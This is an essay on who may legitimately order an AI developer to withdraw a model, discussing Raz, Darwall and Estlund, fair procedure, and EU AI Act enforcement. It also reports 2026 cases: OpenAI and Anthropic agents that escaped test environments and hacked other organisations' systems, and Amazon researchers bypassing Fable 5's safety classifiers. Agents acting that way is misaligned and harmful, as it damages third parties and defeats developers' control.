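An agency might claim authority on the grounds that it makes better decisions, without appealing to democratic approval. Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is the most careful form of this argument. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes its central claim, the normal justification thesis. On this thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

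Suppose a developer has to decide whether to go ahead with each of 100 releases. It would get 8 decisions wrong if it decided alone and 3 wrong if it always followed the regulator. Because obeying would lead to fewer mistakes, the thesis counts in favour of the regulator's authority over releases.

A developer that listens to the regulator but keeps the final say may make more mistakes than one that always obeys. Suppose the developer is wrong about 8 of the releases and the regulator about 3, including one that both get wrong. They then disagree about 9 releases, and the regulator is right about 7 of those. If the developer overrules the regulator in the three cases where it feels surest, and is right in one of them, it corrects one mistake and adds two, so it ends up with 4 errors instead of 3. Overruling helps only if the developer is right more than half the time when it does so, and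 in these disagreements it is usually wrong. This is why Raz thinks an authoritative order should replace the subject's own weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more thing to weigh.

As Viehoff notes, reliability depends on how serious someone's mistakes are as well as how many they make. If the developer's eight mistakes are all needless week-long delays, and one of the regulator's three leads to the release of a model that gets people killed, the developer does better deciding alone.

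*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out Raz's further conditions. The authority must base its orders on the reasons that already apply to the subject. For the developer, those include its duties to the neighbour as well as its interest in profit, so the regulator can meet this condition even when its order costs the company money. A minister who withdraws the chatbot because of an unflattering answer does not meet it, because that reason has nothing to do with the developer's duties. Getting the right answer must also matter more than deciding for oneself. People should mostly choose their own spouses, for example, even if they choose badly. A company has no comparable interest in making its own decisions about poisonous gas, though it may have one in deciding what research to pursue.

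Finally, the subject must be able to know that the authority meets the conditions. This is a serious problem in practice, because a real developer doesn't have figures like the invented ones used here. People can see that releasing a model was a mistake if it hurts someone, but when a regulator stops a model, the developer usually never learns whether it would have hurt anyone. A regulator could therefore block every model and appear to have made no mistakes.

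Viehoff observes that you can recognise a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because you know whether the shoes fit. But to check somebody's record on moral questions, you have to rely on your own moral views. Chemists can settle whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, but an order to withdraw a useful chatbot also depends on the moral question of how many such accidents are acceptable. People with different values will identify different experts on that question, and Viehoff concludes that expertise is unlikely to give anyone authority over a whole diverse society.

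Authority based on expertise also depends on who receives the order. If one careful developer misjudges only 2 releases in 100 and the regulator misjudges 3, the regulator's expertise gives it no authority over that developer, though it would still have authority over the others. Every developer would have a motive to believe that its own judgment was better than the regulator's.

Darwall's objection would stand even if all the figures were public. He imagines that he would save better for retirement if he did whatever a financial expert told him. He would be imprudent to ignore her, but however good her record was, she would have no right to his obedience and he would not be accountable to her. According to *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), his complaint is that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind".

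The objection is persuasive if we replace the regulator with a retired engineer who reads the developer's test results as a hobby and is also wrong only 3 times in 100. The developer should read her letters very carefully. If it releases a model against her advice and somebody gets hurt, her letter will be excellent evidence for the injured person's complaint that the developer was reckless. But the engineer can't complain that the developer disobeyed her, because her accuracy doesn't give her the authority to issue orders.

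David Estlund made a parallel point in Cato Unbound (2006), in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more political power. He called the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule if Catholicism were true. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise. People could reasonably suspect that the educated share some bias that nobody has yet thought to test for. AI specialists could be suspected of bias too, since many have worked for developers or own shares in them.

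In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that majorities boss people too. If it is arrogant to boss people because you know better, he asked, how much more arrogant is it when you don't? Estlund answered that he had never denied that there could be legitimate bosses, only that knowing best was enough to make someone one. Mulligan argues that if reasonable objections can defeat rule by experts, they defeat democracy as well. That may be a problem for Estlund's test of acceptability, but it does not show that knowing best gives someone the right to command. The retired engineer's knowledge gives no such right, whether or not elections do.

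Raz agrees that the financial expert has no authority to command Darwall, though she has authority over what he should believe. Once she has told him which fund is best and he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so she does not meet the normal justification thesis. In McBride's reconstruction, the expert's instruction can remove the gap in knowledge that might have supported her authority. Raz contrasts this with cases where someone has to coordinate many people or set a boundary that the facts do not determine.

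The reply saves the thesis but makes it much less useful to a regulator whose only advantage is knowledge. If that regulator tells a sensible developer that a release is dangerous, the developer will believe it and hold the model back without being ordered to. An order adds something to this advice when developers need to coordinate. Two rivals might each gladly spend another month on testing but fear that the other won't, or a limit on dangerous answers could reasonably be one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, but everyone needs to use the same figure. The retired engineer could not solve either problem, however good her judgement, because the rivals have no reason to expect each other to follow her. A regulator can solve them because of its position, so we need to know how it came to hold that position.

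Expertise can still be a good reason for giving someone a position of authority. Viehoff separates the claim that we must obey people because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has another source. A legislature can create an AI agency and require that its head understand machine learning, and the head's orders then bind because of the office. It can also keep experts in an advisory role. Gossop and Hall's *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* describes this arrangement in the United Kingdom, where ministers have no obligation to accept expert advice. David Nutt lost his post as chair of the advisory council on drugs after he kept publicly stating a view contrary to government policy. Even if the minister was wrong about drugs, Nutt had no power to set the policy.

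### Fair procedure

A ministry with a sound mandate can still treat a developer badly. Buchanan and Keohane developed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which are far removed from voters and work where people disagree deeply about what justice requires. Under this standard, a body should not persist in serious injustice, should deliver benefits that a feasible alternative would not, and should follow its own declared procedures. Because outsiders can rarely check this directly, it should also publish information, justify its controversial decisions, and let critics challenge those decisions and the way it is held accountable for them.

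These criteria apply to institutions. For a single order to an AI developer, they and the ordinary principles of administrative law suggest five tests:

| Test | What the body giving the order should do | How the ministry could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | State in advance what counts as too dangerous | It sets the limit after seeing the auditor's figure |
| Reasons | Explain the order, with evidence that others can check | It cites "safety concerns" and withholds the test results |
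| Equal treatment | Apply the same standard to every developer | A domestic rival's chatbot gives the same advice and stays on sale |
| Hearing | Let the developer and others affected respond | It ignores proof that the auditor tested an old version |
| Review | Let someone independent correct or cancel the order | The official who signed the order decides the appeal |

The tests help to catch mistakes, and they also bear on whether the developer has a duty to obey. A body that asks others to set aside their judgement should give them some assurance that it has used its own judgement properly. Secrecy undermines that assurance. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so that the buyer can reasonably assume the worst without knowing what is wrong with it.

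An institution can treat parties unequally even when all its documents look correct. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that during the 1990s the IMF systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI agency that enforced a strict safety rule against everyone except the president's friends would have the same defect, even if every company it punished had broken the rule.

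Emergencies justify acting before holding a hearing. If the chatbot is putting people in hospital every day, the ministry can withdraw it tonight and hear the developer next week. The ministry may also have to keep some evidence confidential, since publishing the exact question that produces a recipe for poison would spread the recipe, but a judge can still see the evidence in private. An emergency only justifies delaying the hearing, though, so a temporary order that the ministry renews for a year without one does not meet the standard of fair procedure.

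Some failures weaken an order's authority more than others. Buchanan and Keohane weigh their substantive criteria together, so an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate if it protects people from something terrible and nothing better is available. If a ministry sends its reasons two days late, the developer can complain but is not entitled to keep selling. If the ministry fixed the result in advance to help a competitor, the duty to obey is much more doubtful.

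Good procedure cannot create authority on its own. A campaign group could publish a standard, hold a scrupulous hearing, give detailed reasons and appoint a retired judge to hear appeals, and the developer still would not have to obey its verdict, though it might be wise to consider the reasons. Abiri recommends reasons and a "credible second look" partly because research on procedural justice finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when someone explains them. This helps to explain why a fair ministry gets more cooperation, but an unauthorised body could get the same cooperation by the same means, so the finding does not show that anyone has a duty to obey.

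### Who should have a say

The hearing test mentions "others affected", but it is not obvious who they are. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while the all-subjected principle limits that say to those the decision binds.

Taken literally, the second principle would make the developer the only voter on whether its model is withdrawn. Its defenders usually apply it to everyone who lives under the legal system that issues the order. That includes the neighbour and the local users, but excludes users abroad who would lose the service in a worldwide shutdown and people abroad whom the model endangers.

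Erman and Furendal take the more inclusive view, arguing that for AI governance to be democratic, the people whom AI affects should decide its goals together, directly or indirectly and on equal terms. But a general-purpose model affects nearly everyone a little and some people a great deal. Suppose a million people would miss a model's help with recipes, while a thousand could be seriously harmed if a neighbour followed its advice on drains. With equal votes, the million would win. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, raises this problem for the philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose theory would count a law as illegitimate if people had equal votes but unequal stakes. We could weight votes by stake instead, but then somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

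No existing body could hold such a vote, either. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that legitimacy requires giving everyone in the world an equal say, because no institutions exist to count the votes and no global public debates common questions. They rely on outside groups to gather information, criticise, and bring neglected interests to decision-makers' attention.

It seems better to give people different kinds of say depending on their connection to the decision. People who live under a law should be able to vote for those who make it. The company that receives an order should get notice, a hearing and an appeal. Others whom the order would seriously affect should be able to submit evidence and get an answer, wherever they live. The foreign user could then tell the ministry that a worldwide shutdown would disable her clinic, but she could not veto an order that protects the neighbour.

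A say of this kind is worth little if it cannot change anything. The Institute for Human Rights and Business complains in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that companies building data centres consult communities about water and electricity but share no power with them. It recommends enforceable agreements between companies and residents where residents are strong enough to negotiate them. Unlike consultation, such an agreement gives residents claims they can take to court.

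### When developers decide for themselves

Developers make most decisions about AI models without any outside order, and there is a respectable case for leaving it that way. People may generally do as they like with what they have made until someone shows a reason to stop them, so whoever gives the order must first justify it. Developers also know their own models far better than outsiders do and can fix a fault the same day. When ten developers decide separately, one company's mistake need not affect the others, whereas a regulator's mistake affects all ten.

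Regulators have bad incentives too. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration became a national hero for refusing to approve it. *New Rules for New Drugs* argues that, until the AIDS crisis, officials learned that they would be rewarded for caution but not for approving a drug, however effective it was. An AI regulator could easily learn the same lesson, because if it wrongly blocked a model that would have caught cancers early, the patients would probably never know whom to blame.

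These arguments are strong for decisions whose downsides fall mainly on the developer and on customers who can leave, such as the chatbot's price, tone or choice of features. They are much weaker for danger to third parties, because the neighbour never chose the chatbot and can't cancel a subscription to it. Understanding the models best doesn't entitle the developer to decide what risks other people run, and to think it does is the expert/boss fallacy again. The developer also profits from the release, so it is judging its own case.

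OpenAI's non-profit structure was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. In 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that the board failed partly because it lacked legitimacy, by which they mean the authority to issue binding orders. They want citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies accountable.

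The reversal is weak evidence for that diagnosis. It shows that the board could not enforce its decision, which it may still have been entitled to make. Company law normally lets a board dismiss a chief executive, and the executive accepts this by taking the job. Landemore and Tasioulas are more persuasive when they object that four people could make such a decision while giving staff and the public only the vaguest of explanations. That matters less for the dismissal than for decisions affecting everyone else, because the board's authority over Altman's job gave it no authority to decide what risks the rest of the world should bear.

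Erman and Furendal argue that AI companies have epistemic authority, because others trust their research, and market authority, because of their economic weight. Civil society groups may have moral authority, because they pursue goals that people generally think good. None of this makes them "democratic agents", who decide on behalf of others, because nobody has authorised them to do so. Companies can at most be "agents of democracy" that support values such as openness and accountability. On this view, a developer that publishes every safety test and answers every critic has improved its conduct but still has no mandate to decide for others.

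Some developers have tried to make their decisions more democratic by asking the public. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises disperse much power, because the company chooses the participants and the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Participants might help choose how a chatbot discusses religion, for example, without being asked whether the company should release it. Cohen and Suzor want outsiders to be able to contest decisions that the company never offered for discussion. They argue that this requires the means to organise, independent sources of information, and a separation of powers, so that the company does not judge every complaint against it.

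## Powers of the European Commission under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has held powers over real developers similar to those of the invented ministry in the drain case. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, once a developer places them on the EU market.

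Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models. Every developer must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

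Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that have not signed must show it in some other way.

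### From first question to recall

The Commission's main powers are in *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines.

| Step | When the Commission may take it | What protects the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | The letter must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
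| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit |
| Request measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; a demand to reduce risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Reasons and a hearing, though an urgent measure can come first |
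| Fine (Article 101) | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to cooperate with an earlier step | Preliminary findings, a hearing and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

If the Commission suspected that a model on sale in Europe was helping criminals break into hospital networks, its AI Office, which handles these cases, would normally begin by talking to the developer. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls such dialogues its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. However, the developer cannot insist on a dialogue, because the Act lets the office decide whether to hold one.

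The Commission can then send the developer a letter with questions. The Act calls this a "request", but it is an order in the sense used earlier, because the developer has to answer and the Commission can fine it for refusing or for giving a misleading reply.

If the answers leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. It lets the Office demand whatever access suits the evaluation, including the weights, the source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

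A warning from outside can also prompt an evaluation. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the stricter duties. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* says a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to, and the panel itself cannot give a developer orders.

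Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to meet the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models, to reduce the risk the model poses, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first option oddly leaves out the stricter safety duties in Article 55. So if a developer tests its model carelessly, the Commission has to rely on a fine or on one of the other two options.

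The Act's wording oddly requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand that a developer reduce risk, but apparently not before it orders a withdrawal, which is much harsher. The Commission would still have to show that the withdrawal was necessary, and a court would probably ask why a milder measure would not have worked. If customers use the model online, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because the developer does both by closing access. Neither measure can remove copies of weights that the developer has already published.

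The developer can often avoid such a demand by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. For example, it might promise to block certain questions and to check every month that the block still works. The Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks the promise or gave the Commission false information, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

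In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act. None of the four articles mentions such interim measures, and the provisions the regulation is based on authorise only detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies when it can do so.

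According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, developers facing a measure also have the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance. They must be told the exact grounds for the measure and given at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they must be heard as soon as possible afterwards.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer may then read the documents cited in the findings, except for other companies' secrets. The developer's chosen outside lawyers and experts can see nearly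 all the evidence on file without redactions if they agree to keep it confidential.

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out, but in those cases it usually annuls an unlawful decision without replacing it. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a withdrawal. The developer has to ask the Court for a suspension and comply in the meantime.

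Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission, which must hear them before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint. The regulation gives no such right to the neighbour in the drain case. One dangerous answer about drains would probably not count as a systemic risk anyway, so she would do better to complain to a national product safety authority.

### Retraining and internal use

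Article 93 does not mention retraining. The Commission can demand that a model stop helping people to break into hospitals, and the developer might achieve this by retraining it, filtering its answers or limiting who can use it. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on retraining. Retraining would fit the broad phrase "mitigation measures", but if a filter worked just as well, an order to retrain would go further than necessary. If every filter had failed, the Commission could order retraining, or it could keep the model off the market until the developer found something that worked. Keeping it off the market seems wiser, because the developer's engineers know better than the Commission what will fix the model.

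The Act's copyright rules offer weaker support for retraining. They require developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and a developer can meet both requirements without changing the model's weights. Article 93 does not mention model deletion. Data protection authorities have separate powers over personal data.

A withdrawal under Article 93 covers only the EU market, not the developer's own use of the model. This gap is large because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

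It is unclear whether the Act's other duties apply to internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments. The duties for models begin when a developer places a model on the market, which suggests that they do not cover a model used only in-house. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include supplying the system for the developer's own use in the EU. On this reading, a developer whose Dublin staff write code with an unreleased model has placed that model on the market.

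The same recital, however, exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The argument is also harder to apply if everyone who uses the model works in California, though Pistillo suggests that the Act may still apply if staff in Europe use its output.

The code of practice covers more of what happens inside the company. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. This gives the Commission a good reason to ask a signatory what its unreleased models are doing, and the Commission takes promises under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the code does not give the Commission a clear power to order a signatory to shut down an unreleased model.

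### What the Commission has done since August

Before August, the Commission relied on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. In May, tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no concrete discussion of access. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, noted at the time that the Commission's requests for access would become mandatory in August.

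The Commission soon had a reason to use its powers, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet during tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies briefed the Commission before they told the public.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* adds that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data.

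When a journalist asked about the incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier only described the power, so the developers had no new duty, but they had good reason to take the remark seriously.

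Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as adding that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. Her remark was a reasonable criticism and did not order either company to do anything.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

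On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, even honest answers will leave gaps, and the Commission may need to use its power to examine the models directly.

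The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 5 December it had not announced proceedings against either company, fined them or ordered a withdrawal.

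### The exemption for research and testing

Both companies may have a defence. Article 2(8), as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico disagreed. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

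This rule would be sensible, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on where a test causes damage. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on the live internet. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial run outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody had planned these break-ins.

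The Commission has better arguments. The exclusion covers only tests before release, so it does little to help a developer that was testing a model already on sale. The Commission can also focus on how the company prepared for the test. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that come from developing their most capable models, and Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that never considered that an agent might escape assessed its risks poorly, whether or not an agent later escaped.

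The companies can reply that this leaves the exclusion covering almost nothing, since every risk assessment would bring the testing stage back under the Act. That is a fair objection for models that never reach the market. It is less persuasive for models that developers go on to sell, because the Act would protect safety poorly if developers could ignore everything that went wrong before launch.

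A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests reading it in light of EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. A commercial model's purpose would probably be enough to disqualify it, and an agent that reaches the open internet is no longer under controlled conditions.

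Both companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for incidents that predate its power to impose fines. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, and the companies disclosed their incidents in July. The Commission would have an easier case for fining a company whose risk assessment was still inadequate in September.

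Even a developer with a good defence should answer the Commission's questions. Whether the exclusion applies depends on facts such as which model was running and whether it was already on sale, and the Commission cannot establish these without asking.

### Unelected officials and foreign companies

The officials in the AI Office are unelected, so, as with the ministry, it matters how much elected politicians decided in advance and whether they can correct the result. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) recounts that the elected European Parliament adopted the Act together with the Council, where national governments sit. They decided a good deal in advance, because the Act itself lists withdrawal and recall and caps the fines. Officials did not have to find those powers in an older law.

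A mistaken Commission order is hard to correct. The European Parliament can question a commissioner, and can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot cancel a particular order to withdraw a model from the market. It can change the Act only together with the Council, and normally only after the Commission has proposed the change. In practice, a developer that thinks an order is wrong has to rely on the courts, which can check whether the order is lawful but will usually leave difficult technical judgements to the Commission.

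The objection is strongest where the legislators were vague. They did not decide how much hacking amounts to a systemic risk, or when a withdrawal is "appropriate". Expertise is a reason to leave such questions to the AI Office, but only if the Office has enough of it. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That seems few for supervising the most advanced models of about ten companies, even with the scientific panel's help. If the Office published its thresholds in advance, Parliament could object to them before an emergency.

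Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September that his country would not accept regulation that kept its companies from overtaking China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to sell there. Puzder's remark therefore does not show that the Commission lacks authority. Competition with China may be a reason for leniency, but it does not entitle an American company to sell in Europe on its own terms.

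The August requests also went to Chinese companies, which counts against Trump's accusation, though it would be serious if true. But Virkkunen has said that agents from Google DeepMind and Meta also caused incidents, so the Commission should explain why if only OpenAI and Anthropic face proceedings.

The Commission has less authority over what happens outside Europe. A fine based on worldwide turnover counts sales in Brazil, for example, but only to make the penalty large enough to matter to a big company. A demand to reduce risk can affect Brazilians more directly, because a developer that retrains its model will probably give everyone the new version. But the developer could keep a separate version for Europe, so the Commission has not really imposed its rules on Brazil.

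Punishing a company for a test in California that damages only a business in Australia is much harder to justify. European voters can authorise the Commission to protect the EU market, but not to regulate safety in Australia. The Commission therefore needs an answer to its November question about which incidents happened in Europe before it can show that they fall within its remit.

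## The United States order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the United States Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two AI models offline. Unlike the European Union, the United States had no law for withdrawing AI models from the market, and the department relied on export controls, the rules about what American companies may supply to foreigners. But customers in the United States lost access too.

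### From Amazon's report to the lifting of the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

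Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials about the models, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

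Amazon was an odd source for the warning. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, offered its models to cloud customers, and had early access to Mythos as one of the trusted organisations. None of these roles entitled Amazon to have the models withdrawn, and Jassy does not seem to have demanded it. He reported a weakness and said he was worried about every leading developer's models. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or because the government asked. Amazon had a reason not to exaggerate, since a withdrawal would hurt its investment, but officials still needed to check the finding.

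At about 1 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, an official gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter's main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

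The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off all of them. The order was a withdrawal rather than a shutdown, because the letter still allowed Anthropic's American staff to use the models. But unlike a withdrawal under Article 93, it also restricted internal use by barring the company's foreign staff.

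Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and the talks continued for more than two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but the permission did not cover Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

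By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company announced four undertakings:

- to give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them;
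- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

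Some of these undertakings continue work Anthropic was already doing with the government. Anthropic made the new ones while two of its main products were off the market. Whether those promises bind Anthropic depends largely on whether the pressure was lawful, as it does for a developer pressed into signing a code.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export of goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. If an item needs a licence, the company must apply to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security before sending it abroad. The bureau can impose this requirement by publishing a rule, or it can act faster by privately telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement in the letter applies immediately.

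Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses these letters to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. In Hohfeld's terms, the letters put an exporter under a liability, but only within the bureau's legal powers.

Export law also covers some transfers within the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a French colleague who isn't a US permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is how an export order could apply to foreigners inside the United States.

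Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which he wrote before the text of the letter became public. He thought export law most clearly covers a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who have access to them.

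The answers that customers receive are a second possible target. The export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore need a licence, although answers on harmless subjects would not. To justify banning all foreign access on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

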